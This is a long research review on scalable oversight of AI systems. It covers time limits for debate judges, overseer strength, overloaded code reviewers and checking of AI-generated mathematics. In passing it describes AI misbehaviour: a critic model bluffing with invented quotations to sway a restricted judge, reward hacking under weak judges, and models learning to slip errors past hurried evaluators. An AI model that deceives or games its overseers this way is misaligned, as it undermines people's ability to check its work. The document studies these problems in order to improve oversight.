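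The pilot is a weak test of whether time matters because it never used the 60-second and 120-second limits in the same round. By the third round, the workers had practised and the writers had learned which of their arguments persuaded people. In the main study, workers became about four percentage points more accurate between their first ten tasks and their last ten. Similar practice effects in the pilot would raise accuracy under the later, longer limits, while more persuasive arguments for wrong answers would lower it.

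The range of time limits was also narrow. At an ordinary reading speed, a worker could read only 7 to 13 per cent of a story even in 120 seconds, so workers had to search or skim under every limit. The pilot therefore tested whether a slightly longer search helps, and it provides little evidence about what would happen with ten minutes or half an hour.

### A limit that few judges reach

In the main study, most workers answered before their 90 seconds ran out, so the limit seldom stopped people before they would have stopped by themselves. The median time was 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with snippets, and 57 with snippets and arguments.

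Workers who spent longer on average were no more accurate. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that extra time doesn't help, because it compares different people. A slow reader may need 80 seconds to read what a fast reader reads in 50, and both might still do better with another minute.

Workers earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, which gave them a reason to stop early. Parrish and colleagues estimated that a worker who was right 65 per cent of the time and spent 90 seconds on each task earned $16.40 an hour, or about 14 cents per half minute. A worker with another question to move on to therefore earned more by spending an extra half minute on the current one only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than about 34 percentage points.

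When few judges reach the limit, changing it has little effect on average accuracy, even if time matters a great deal. If the timer cuts off one judgement in five, and a longer limit would make those judgements ten percentage points more accurate, average accuracy would rise by only two points. An experimenter would need about 8,000 judgements at each limit to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise.

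When the time limit is not binding, the gap between these judges and unhurried readers depends largely on how much effort the judges think a question is worth, which varies with their pay and interest. Two experiments with the same 90-second limit could therefore create quite different gaps. Accuracy scores may also leave out some of a protocol's benefit. Workers with snippets finished 15 seconds sooner than workers with only the story, so they used part of the help to save time.

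Still, a time limit can influence people who never reach it. The workers could see the countdown, and some may have decided immediately that they couldn't read properly and done a quick search instead. Parrish and colleagues consider whether 120 seconds was still too short, so that people rushed as much as they had with 60, although in that case the researchers would have expected more variation between workers. Testing a group with the same payments but no time limit would help to settle this, because if its members also stopped after a minute, the limit was not what made the others stop.

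### Why separate studies do not make a curve

One might try to get a wider range of times by combining studies that used stories from QuALITY. Their questions had different numbers of options, so the scores first need a correction for guessing:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

The formula assumes a judge either knows the answer or picks at random. A corrected score of 0 means pure guessing, and 1 means the judge always knows the answer.

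| Judges without help | Time with the story | Options | Accuracy | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY's hurried readers | 45 seconds | 4 | 48.2% | 0.31 |
| Workers in the single-turn debate study | 90 seconds | 2 | 68.0% | 0.36 |
| Judges in the AI-assistant study | 5 minutes | 4 | 48.6% | 0.31 |
| QuALITY's unhurried readers | No limit | 4 | 93.5% | 0.91 |

The rows differ in much more than time, so they don't show that people learn nothing between 45 seconds and five minutes and then learn nearly everything. The 68.0 per cent covers only about half of the questions, those whose wrong option had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers. The 93.5 per cent is the score of three people voting. The five-minute figure leaves out one very fast reader, and including that person would raise the corrected score from 0.31 to 0.42, a larger change than any difference among the first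 three rows.

The correction doesn't make the two formats comparable either. A reader who can rule out two of the four options but has to guess between the other two scores 50 per cent, or 0.33 after correction. If the experimenter removes the two implausible options in advance, the same reader still scores 50 per cent, but the corrected score is 0. The single-turn study similarly kept only the correct option and a tempting wrong one.

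### How to run a proper sweep

A sweep of time limits would use the same questions at every limit and randomly assign judges to limits ranging from seconds to hours, with and without the protocol. Extra minutes matter less as the total grows, so multiplying the limit at each step makes sense, for example from 30 seconds to 2, 8, 32 and 128 minutes. Each judge should see only one question per story, since someone who has spent 32 minutes on a story would already know it when answering a second question. Hourly pay plus a bonus for accuracy would remove the reward for rushing. The experimenter should also record how long judges take and how many run out of time.

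Let A₀(t) be the accuracy of judges working alone with limit t, and A₁(t) the accuracy of judges who have the protocol and the same limit. The benefit of the protocol is

B(t) = A₁(t) − A₀(t).

A second measure is the time-equivalent of the help, meaning the extra unaided minutes that would give the same accuracy. To find it, the experimenter looks for the limit s at which judges working alone do as well as judges with the protocol do at t, so that A₀(s) = A₁(t). The time-equivalent is s − t. The following figures are invented to show how the two measures differ:

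| Time limit | Correct alone | Correct with protocol | Benefit | Time-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 55% | 60% | 5 points | 1.5 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 6 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 24 minutes |
| 32 minutes | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 96 minutes |
| 128 minutes | 90% | 92% | 2 points | Outside the tested range |

The benefit is ten points in three of the rows, but its value in minutes rises from 6 to 96 because judges working alone improve more slowly as they get more time. The minutes may be more useful to someone deciding whether to use a protocol, since they can be compared with the cost of running it.

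The time-equivalent is unreliable where the unaided curve is nearly flat, because a small error in accuracy then produces a large error in the estimated minutes. In the single-turn study, snippets raised accuracy on the questions in the table above from 68.0 to 73.3 per cent at 90 seconds, while the pilot found hardly any gain from an extra 30 seconds. The snippets were therefore probably worth more than 30 seconds of searching, but we cannot tell how much more.

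Such an experiment is affordable. Detecting a rise from 65 to 75 per cent with 80 per cent probability takes about 330 judgements in each group. With five time limits and two conditions, the experiment needs about 3,300 judgements, which would take at most about 1,900 hours and cost at most about $38,000 at $20 an hour. The two groups with the longest limit account for three quarters of the cost.

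### What each kind of gap predicts

If the gap between overseers and more capable AI systems is purely quantitative, judges working alone will eventually reach the accuracy of the untimed labels, and an effective oversight protocol will get them there sooner. The protocol's benefit should be small when judges barely have time to read the help, grow as they get more time, and then shrink towards zero as they become able to do without it. Any gain from the protocol could then be matched by giving unaided judges a finite amount of extra time.

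When the gap is qualitative, such as a judge's ignorance of property law, unaided accuracy levels off too low as the time allowed increases. A protocol that works would raise that level, so it would still help at the longest time limits. The time-equivalent would not be finite, because no amount of unaided time gives the same accuracy. If the protocol fails, aided accuracy levels off at about the same level as unaided accuracy, or lower because the arguments mislead people.

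On many tasks, more time would probably close only part of the gap between unaided judges and experts. The unaided judges' scores would rise for a while and then level off below the experts' score, and the level they reached would show how much of the gap time can close. An experiment with only a short limit cannot separate the part that time can close from the part it can't, because the curves may look the same over the first few minutes.

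Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that in an ideal debate, the judge needs hardly any more look-ups for a long text than for a short one. If human judges behave similarly, doubling the length of a story should roughly double the time they need alone but hardly change the time they need with a debate. The protocol's time-equivalent would therefore grow with the length of the text. Testing this requires stories of several lengths as well as several time limits.

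### People with more and less time

For *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected people's answers to questions that call for slow thought. Some were estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and others asked whether a politician's statement was true. FHI, the Oxford institute that published the report, says that people gave better answers when they had more time for thinking and research. The participants had no oversight protocol, so this is evidence only about how time affects unaided judgment.

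*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* varied both time and AI assistance. In the study, 393 people had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay recommending a decision on a civic question, based on documents of uneven reliability. They could use a language model throughout, only in the first third of the time, only in the last third, or not at all.

People who had the model from the start wrote better essays than people who began alone when both had 10 minutes, but worse essays when both had 30. The extra 20 minutes substantially improved the essays of those who began alone, but did little for those who began with the model. With 30 minutes, those who began with the model also remembered less of the documents.

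Early help thus went from beneficial to harmful, which contradicts both of the simple predictions. Both depend on an assisted judge using the remaining time as well as a judge working alone, and the essay writers apparently did not. Writing an essay is different from deciding whether an AI system is right, but an assisted judge could easily make the same mistake and stop reading once a plausible answer appears.

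*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that time pressure increased people's overreliance on an AI system and made people without AI assistance less accurate. When the system gave its advice before people made a decision, they took an average of 60 seconds without time pressure and 43 with it. When the advice came afterwards, they took 95 and 66 seconds. Getting the advice first gave a better balance of speed and accuracy under time pressure, but the two orders worked about equally well without it.

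*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reports that time pressure clearly lowered performance when participants worked without the advice, but that the decline was less evident when they had it. Participants also gave the advice more weight when they were hurried. An experimenter who varied the time limit and measured only accuracy could therefore mistake growing deference for a protocol that works especially well at short limits. Telling the two apart would require looking separately at cases where the advice was wrong.

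### Varying the judge's strength instead

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied ability rather than time, by pairing language models of different strengths. They measured strength in Elo points, a rating system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. In an oversight game, the overseer's chance of success is

1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400)),

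where O is the overseer's rating in that game and S is the rating of the system it oversees. Equal ratings give 50 per cent. If the overseer is 100 points behind, its chance is 36 per cent, and if it is 400 behind, about 9 per cent.

Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, based on people's votes between models' answers, and separate ratings for how well it judged and how well it debated. Engels and colleagues expected the separate ratings to change in three phases as the general rating rose. Below some minimum, a model would not be able to play the game at all. Above it, more general ability would bring better play, until further ability made no difference.

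In the debate game, two models argued for opposing answers over three rounds and a third judged without access to any source article. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, stronger models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. The results were similar for QuALITY and a set of logic problems. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, neither judging nor debating performance changed much with the model's ability. Each set contained only 20 questions, so the details are uncertain, but on three of the four sets the judge's performance rose fairly steadily with ability. Nobody has shown that a judge's performance in a debate rises as steadily with the time allowed.

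Engels and colleagues also used their fitted lines to calculate how often a weak model could successfully oversee one with a general rating 400 points higher. The calculation allowed intermediate models to oversee one another where that helped. The success rate was 51.7 per cent for debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent for the three other games, which involved finding a secret killer among the players, detecting sabotaged code and containing an AI system.

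Debate looks far safer in this comparison mainly because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. The 51.7 per cent figure falls to a score of 0.03 when corrected for guessing. It is also an extrapolation, since the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart.

The three phases suggest another explanation for the flat results in the single-turn pilot. Time may also have a minimum, below which a few more seconds don't help because the judge still cannot follow the story. Limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds might all fall below it. But a stronger model also knows more and reasons better, so the curves that Engels and colleagues found for ability do not show what a curve for time would look like.

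### Giving a model less room to think

Experimenters can approximate a time limit more closely by keeping the judge model fixed and limiting how much it reasons. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, while training a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model judged the solutions, and its verdicts were used as the reward. In the debate version, a critic argued against each solution before the judge decided.

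When the judge reasoned normally and saw one critique, the trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic. Letting the solver reply to the critique did not improve accuracy further. The researchers then switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its answer to fewer than 50 words. Under these conditions the reply did help, and the trained model became nearly as accurate as it had been with the unrestricted judge and a single critique.

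One more round of debate made up for most of the loss from restricting the judge, which resembles a time-equivalent measured in reasoning instead of minutes. The equivalence holds only for the trained model's accuracy, because the restricted judge's verdicts were less reliable from the start. The researchers also tested only two settings and changed the hidden reasoning and the answer length together, so the results do not give a curve.

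The restriction also changed how the critic behaved. Against the normal judge, it mostly pointed out skipped steps or quibbled over the problem's wording. Against the restricted judge, when the solver could not reply, it usually bluffed by inventing quotations or claiming that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. An experimenter who varies the time limit but shows every judge the same arguments would miss this change in behavior. If debaters can learn what hurried judges overlook, the experimenter needs to train separate debaters for each limit.

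When there was no critic, even the unrestricted judge's answers shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as training went on, and its checking became more superficial. Like the crowdworkers who answered before their 90 seconds were up, it used less than it was allowed, so a judge's limit is a poor measure of the time or space it actually uses.

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) covers a much wider range of budgets, measured in tokens. It tests a form of debate in which several models read one another's answers and then vote. It compares this with self-consistency, a simpler method in which a model answers repeatedly and the most common answer is taken. With equal budgets, self-consistency did at least as well as debate in 93 per cent of 980 comparisons. Its advantage was largest when budgets were tight and nearly disappeared when they were loose, because reading the other answers used up a smaller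 share of a loose budget.

This method has no separate judge, so the study does not test oversight. But the pattern is what one would expect if reading arguments takes time away from a hurried judge's own checking. It suggests that the benefit of debate could be negative at very short time limits and increase as the limit grows.

Testing many time limits with model judges is inexpensive, but people may not respond to the limits in the same way. Carro and colleagues found a difference between people and models when they combined several judges' verdicts. Groups of people who used weighted voting improved from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent accuracy after reading debates, while none of the group methods significantly improved the models' accuracy. An experimenter could use models to find the range of limits where results change most, then test people at a few limits within it.

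## Where reviewers already run out of time

Limiting judges' time assumes that overseers are short of time, and in 2026 two groups of people who checked AI systems' work already were. At one company that adopted AI coding tools, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many code changes as before, and in October mathematicians received 722 AI-generated manuscripts in one day. Both groups ran short because the work arrived faster than they could check it, not because anyone had set them a time limit.

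### Code review at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and analysed 196,212 pull requests.

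The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By the end of the study |
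|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| People approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI reviewer checked it | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 in April 2026. By these percentages, the number that people commented on rose from about 39 to 65, but the number that no person reviewed at all rose from about 11 to 99.

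The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviews with comments also became slower. The slowest tenth of these pull requests took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the increase, 114 hours at the peak, and still about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its code through this queue, and late in the study it began letting AI reviewers approve some changes automatically.

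He and colleagues know whether reviewers left a comment, but not how many minutes they spent reading. Someone who approves a change silently may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have only glanced at the title. The reviewers could also decide when to stop, as could the crowdworkers in the timed debates who answered before their 90 seconds ran out. To imitate this, an experimenter would give judges a long queue and let them divide their time among the items, instead of setting the same limit for each.

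The company was especially favourable to AI tools because it didn't limit spending on them and had many new code repositories. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and that smaller increase could be due to chance. Reviewers at companies with mostly old code may therefore see a smaller increase in work to review.

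### What merge and revert rates can reveal

The surge in new code caused no obvious collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat. The share that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly.

They also found that a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging AI-written code than the same developer was after merging other code. But developers were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than repairing more mistakes.

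We cannot tell from these rates whether reviewers caught as many errors as before. Reviewers themselves decide what to merge, so lenient reviewers would keep the merge rate high. Developers revert a change only if someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. If people read less of the code, they may notice fewer problems, and the revert rate could fall while errors accumulate. He and colleagues acknowledge that both rates miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

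The company's records are evidence that attention is scarce, but they contain nothing equivalent to untimed labels, so the error rate is unknown. To estimate it, engineers could review 300 randomly chosen, silently approved pull requests without time pressure and count the serious errors. If 5 per cent had serious errors, the margin of error would be about 2.5 points either way. The result would matter even more to a developer who used such approvals as training feedback, because training against hurried evaluators can teach a model to get errors past them.

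### An hour to review twelve hours of work

Reviewers may also fall behind because each piece of work gets larger. METR, which evaluates AI systems, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model succeeds at half the time.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is therefore a safer figure.

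If an engineer has one hour to review work that would take a skilled colleague 12 hours, the review gets about 8 per cent of the time the work would take. The crowdworkers in the single-turn debate study had a similar share, with 90 seconds being 5 to 10 per cent of the time people usually need to read those stories. If models took on tasks twice as long and the engineer still had an hour, the share would fall to about 4 per cent.

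However, a person normally has to read a story to know what happens in it, while an engineer can check a program without writing it again. With good tests, an hour might be plenty. METR's figure also measures what models can do, not how long people spend reviewing their work. It does suggest that such reviews would matter, because a model fails half the time on tasks at the length of its horizon.

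### Seven hundred manuscripts in a day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 372 families of related results. An unreleased model produced most of the manuscripts. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

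Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted Lean code for 127 of the solved problems, or about a third. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that OpenAI's notes put the figure at roughly 42 per cent of the main results. By either count, most of the results still needed a human to check them.

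Some errors surfaced almost immediately. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. It withdrew the three because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

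Most of the reading will take much longer. Many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, and the list of abstracts alone takes up about 40. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered seven of them relevant, and that only one had a Lean check.

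OpenAI later announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of modern physics, but has not published it. Five physicists are deciding what to do with the proof and want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

We can't infer an error rate from the errors found so far either. The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised on the first day are 2.4 per cent of the total, but nobody had read most of the others closely by then. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, argued that the proofs must be fairly reliable, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and had found few. This is some evidence, but he wrote soon after the release, when few people could have worked through a 100-page proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told *Scientific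 American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

### Using AI to find the errors

Other AI systems can do some of this checking. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a system called OSVerify that works in two stages:

1. One model divides a proof into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each.
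2. Another model takes each suspected error separately and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.

Like debate, the method relies on a flaw being quicker to check than to find. Nie and colleagues used OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints, which may or may not belong to the October release. In each preprint, it found mistakes that OpenAI's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

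Nie and colleagues also calculate how much reading such a filter saves. Let *p* be the share of results that are valid, *r* the share of invalid results that the filter rejects, and *f* the share of valid results that it rejects by mistake. For each valid result that gets past the filter, the number that experts must review is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *f*)).

If one result in ten is valid and there is no filter, experts review ten results for each valid one. Nie and colleagues tested filters on research-level problems and allowed them to reject at most 5 per cent of the valid solutions. When they asked a model for repeated verdicts and counted its votes, it rejected 35.9 per cent of the invalid solutions, which would reduce the ten reviews to about seven. The OSVerify filter, using the same model, rejected 58.0 per cent, which would reduce the ten to about five.

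A filter saves much less work when most results are valid, as Sutherland expects OpenAI's to be. If nine in ten were valid, experts without a filter would review about 1.1 results for each valid one, and even a perfect filter could only reduce this to 1. Experts would still have to read nearly everything, so the more useful part of OSVerify would be its list of suspected errors, which could direct them to particular steps.

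An AI reviewer's failure to find errors is also weak evidence that a proof is correct. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by leading AI models found no error in the draft, but OSVerify then found one that affected three places. Similar missed errors could be accumulating at the software company, where AI reviewers now check more of the code than people do.

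### Waiting for a reader or defeating one

A Lean check can replace most of the reading, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one the paper claims to prove, which usually means reading a small part of the code. *Studying proof data with proof theory* cites work by Kallel and El Louadi on another collection of AI-written results, in which the statements a person had to inspect were a small fraction of the proof the computer had checked. The person's task then resembles that of the judge in the theory of debate, who checks a few places in a very long argument.

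Confirming that Lean code matches a written proof can still take weeks. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), which reports that OpenAI's Lean code does not faithfully match the written proof. One lemma, for example, is stronger in the written proof than in the code. Hansen believes the code does contain a valid solution, so the result may well be true even if the written argument is faulty. OpenAI has said that its models may have produced two different proofs.

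For many of the 722 manuscripts, the obstacle is that no suitable expert has had time to read them. In those cases the gap is quantitative, and a time limit imitates it well. The sign error and the mistakes in the 11 preprints were of this kind, since experts could recognise them once someone pointed them out.

Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague of Melissa Lee, a professor at Monash University, tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He told her that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop.

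Such reactions do not show that the mathematics is beyond human understanding, because bad writing can have the same effect, as it did with the school mathematics solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. To find out, someone could rewrite an unintelligible paper, defining every term and filling in every missing step, and give it back to the same specialists. If they could then follow the proof, the writing was the problem, but if they still could not after months of work, the gap would look more like one of ability.

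## Is the gap one of time or of ability?

A specialist who cannot follow an AI-written proof after a month may need another month, or may never follow it. Researchers disagree about whether people who oversee advanced AI systems will usually lack time or ability. If they usually lack ability, experimenters who use time limits need evidence that rushed people fail in similar ways to people who lack the ability.

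### A small budget for each action

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that the gap is mainly one of time. In the situation Shlegeris considers more central, people could eventually understand any one of an AI system's actions, but there are too many to investigate each for that long. Shlegeris agrees that the case people usually picture also matters, in which an extremely powerful system's actions have properties too subtle for humans to understand. When time is the constraint, oversight protocols are useful because they give better verdicts for the same amount of human time, or equally good verdicts for less.

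Suppose a developer employs 1,000 reviewers for 40 hours a week, and its AI systems take a million actions a week that need a verdict. The reviewers then have 2.4 minutes per action. They could easily spend 400 hours on one action that took that long to understand, because their 40,000 hours a week are enough for 100 such investigations, but they don't know which 100 actions to choose.

In this argument, understanding an action means being able to tell how good it is. One commenter on the post gives the example of an AI system that adds a feature to a program. The reviewer has to know what the change was supposed to do, parts of the existing code, and the tests the system wrote, but does not need to know the best way to write the feature.

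Shlegeris makes an exception for very subtle actions. If checking an action would cost more than the AI project's entire budget, it makes no practical difference whether people could have understood it with unlimited money. He doesn't expect this to be the main problem at first, because he thinks much of the risk comes from early transformative systems that "aren't that much smarter than humans". He finds it implausible that people who spent the whole project's budget on checking a dangerous action by such a system would miss the danger, but very plausible that people with the usual budget for one action would miss it.

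This is a forecast, and the post has no measurements to support it. Shlegeris would like research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources people put into it, for example when they search code for deliberately hidden weaknesses.

His argument supports using time limits, but not necessarily very short ones. If powerful models learn a lot from each human verdict used in training, developers could collect fewer verdicts and spend more time on each. In the example above, reducing the number from a million to 10,000 would give reviewers four hours per action, and an experiment with a 90-second limit would make their job look much harder than it was.

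Shlegeris also distinguishes between throughput, the number of verdicts reviewers can produce, and latency, the delay before a verdict arrives. Hiring more reviewers increases throughput. But if each verdict takes four hours, an AI agent that needs permission for a risky action still has to wait four hours. A developer may therefore hurry its reviewers even when it has plenty of them.

Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's inventors, replied under the post with "+1 to the quantitative story". He cited doubly-efficient debate as the purest quantitative case. He also cited obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find, as a step back towards the non-quantitative story, so even debate theory contains problems that more of the judge's time would not solve.

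### Judgements that more minutes do not improve

Irving is also a co-author of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which gives more weight to the limits of human judgement. It considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. Some of that research involves tasks with no clear criteria for success, where human judgement is systematically flawed. If people's mistakes are all biased in the same direction, asking more people or giving them more time may only make them surer of the wrong answer.

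The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. They needed time, but also new measurements and a new theory, which a reviewer with an extra afternoon cannot be expected to produce.

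AI agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model being tested that researchers are checking whether it secretly pursues its own goals. A reviewer who noticed the name could change it in seconds. Other clues may be harder to find, because language models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle cues.

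Some arguments for an advanced system's safety might rely on concepts that people don't have, or on rules of thumb that an AI system learned from vast amounts of data. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that people might then be unable to identify errors in those arguments at all. This is the clearest case of a qualitative gap, but it is a prediction about future systems.

A reviewer can check every piece of evidence correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose ten research papers each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on the same assumption, which has a 20 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 20 per cent. Reading each paper more slowly doesn't help unless the reviewer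 recognises the shared assumption.

A distinction in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) helps describe the disagreement. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, and need not be any faster at work that people can do. Bostrom compares the difference between a quality superintelligence and humans to the difference between humans and other animals.

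A time limit imitates a gap in speed well. While a judge works for one hour, a system that thinks 1,000 times faster can do about half a year of full-time work. An experimenter who cannot speed up the system can get a similar ratio by giving the judge less time. Bostrom's remaining category, a collective superintelligence of many smaller minds, creates much the same shortage of time, because thousands of agents can produce more work than their overseers can read.

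Some gaps in ability cannot be closed with more time. A dog understands a contract no better after a week of study than after a minute. The gap between people and future AI systems may be much smaller, but to the extent that it is of the same kind, limiting a competent judge's time does not reproduce it.

### Years of study are also time

Someone who favours the quantitative view can reply that people acquire expertise by spending time. A judge who cannot answer a question about property law could go to law school. On this view, the untrained judge is short of time just as the hurried judge is, but by years rather than minutes.

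Those years of training need not be prohibitive, because a trained reviewer can judge many actions. If training takes 4,000 hours and the reviewer goes on to judge 20,000 actions, it adds only 12 minutes per action.

*Genius dogs*, a post on a mailing list, takes the idea to its extreme, arguing that any person of normal intelligence could carry out any mechanical computation with enough scrap paper, time and patience. If a superintelligence's thinking is also computation, a fast enough person could do the same, "provided she run an appropriate program". That condition is a serious problem for the reply, because the person would first need the program, and could follow its instructions without understanding what they achieved. Such a judge could reproduce an AI system's answer step by step without knowing whether it was true.

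Ordinary study depends on people who already understand the subject, as law students depend on their teachers and textbooks. If an AI system's work is beyond every expert, the judge may have to learn from the system they are supposed to check. People could still develop the missing knowledge by doing their own research, as physicists did with light, but that could take decades.

The reply also does little to justify short time limits in experiments. Even if more time is all a person would need to get a legal education, they can't get one in the hour they have to reach a verdict, and their mistakes depend on what they know during that hour. Whether the gap would close in the time a real overseer could expect to have therefore matters more to an experimenter than whether it would close with unlimited time.

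### Twenty minutes of research

The second study by Recchia and colleagues, who also reanalysed the 2022 conversations with an AI assistant, shows what people do with extra minutes when they lack expertise. They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, who each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Experts had verified the answers.

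For each question, a participant did the following:

1. They said how likely each option was to be right.
2. They read an answer from GPT-4 and revised their estimate. They knew that these answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In fact, 75 per cent were correct.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI chatbots, and gave a final estimate.

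Half of the participants, chosen at random, also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. A separate group of ten people did the research without help from GPT-4.

| Help | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, its list of research points, and online research | 73% |
| Online research only | 73% |
| GPT-4's answers without a human judge | 75% |

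The 106 participants had a combined 1,700 hours or so for research, yet they would have done just as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. The research lists did not help either. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Twenty minutes and a search engine seem to have closed a good part of the gap for non-experts in this study. People who answered such questions without any research did only slightly better than chance, whereas the group without AI help reached 73 per cent. That group had only ten people, so the margin of error is about nine points either way. Their scores also varied widely. Two people scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50 and 58 per cent.

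More worryingly, when GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after spending 20 minutes looking for evidence. Their confidence rose less than when GPT-4 was right, so the research had some value. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They suspect that finding support for any of GPT-4's claims made people trust its conclusion more.

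One of the Lojban questions shows how easily this can happen. Participants had to choose the better translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The two options differed in one word, "klaku" or "krixa". GPT-4 explained the whole sentence, including the opening words, which mean "at the funeral". A participant who looked up those words would have found that GPT-4 was right about them and felt reassured. But both options began with those words, so checking them didn't help the participant choose.

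The experiment used only one target time, so it cannot show whether accuracy would have levelled off or kept rising with more time. The later participants, 39 of the 106, could take longer than 20 minutes and earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but few used the extra time. The 20 minutes probably did not limit most of them. They stopped because they thought they had done enough. Recchia and colleagues call for experiments on whether more time helps or harms judges whose first belief is wrong.

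### Knowing what one has missed

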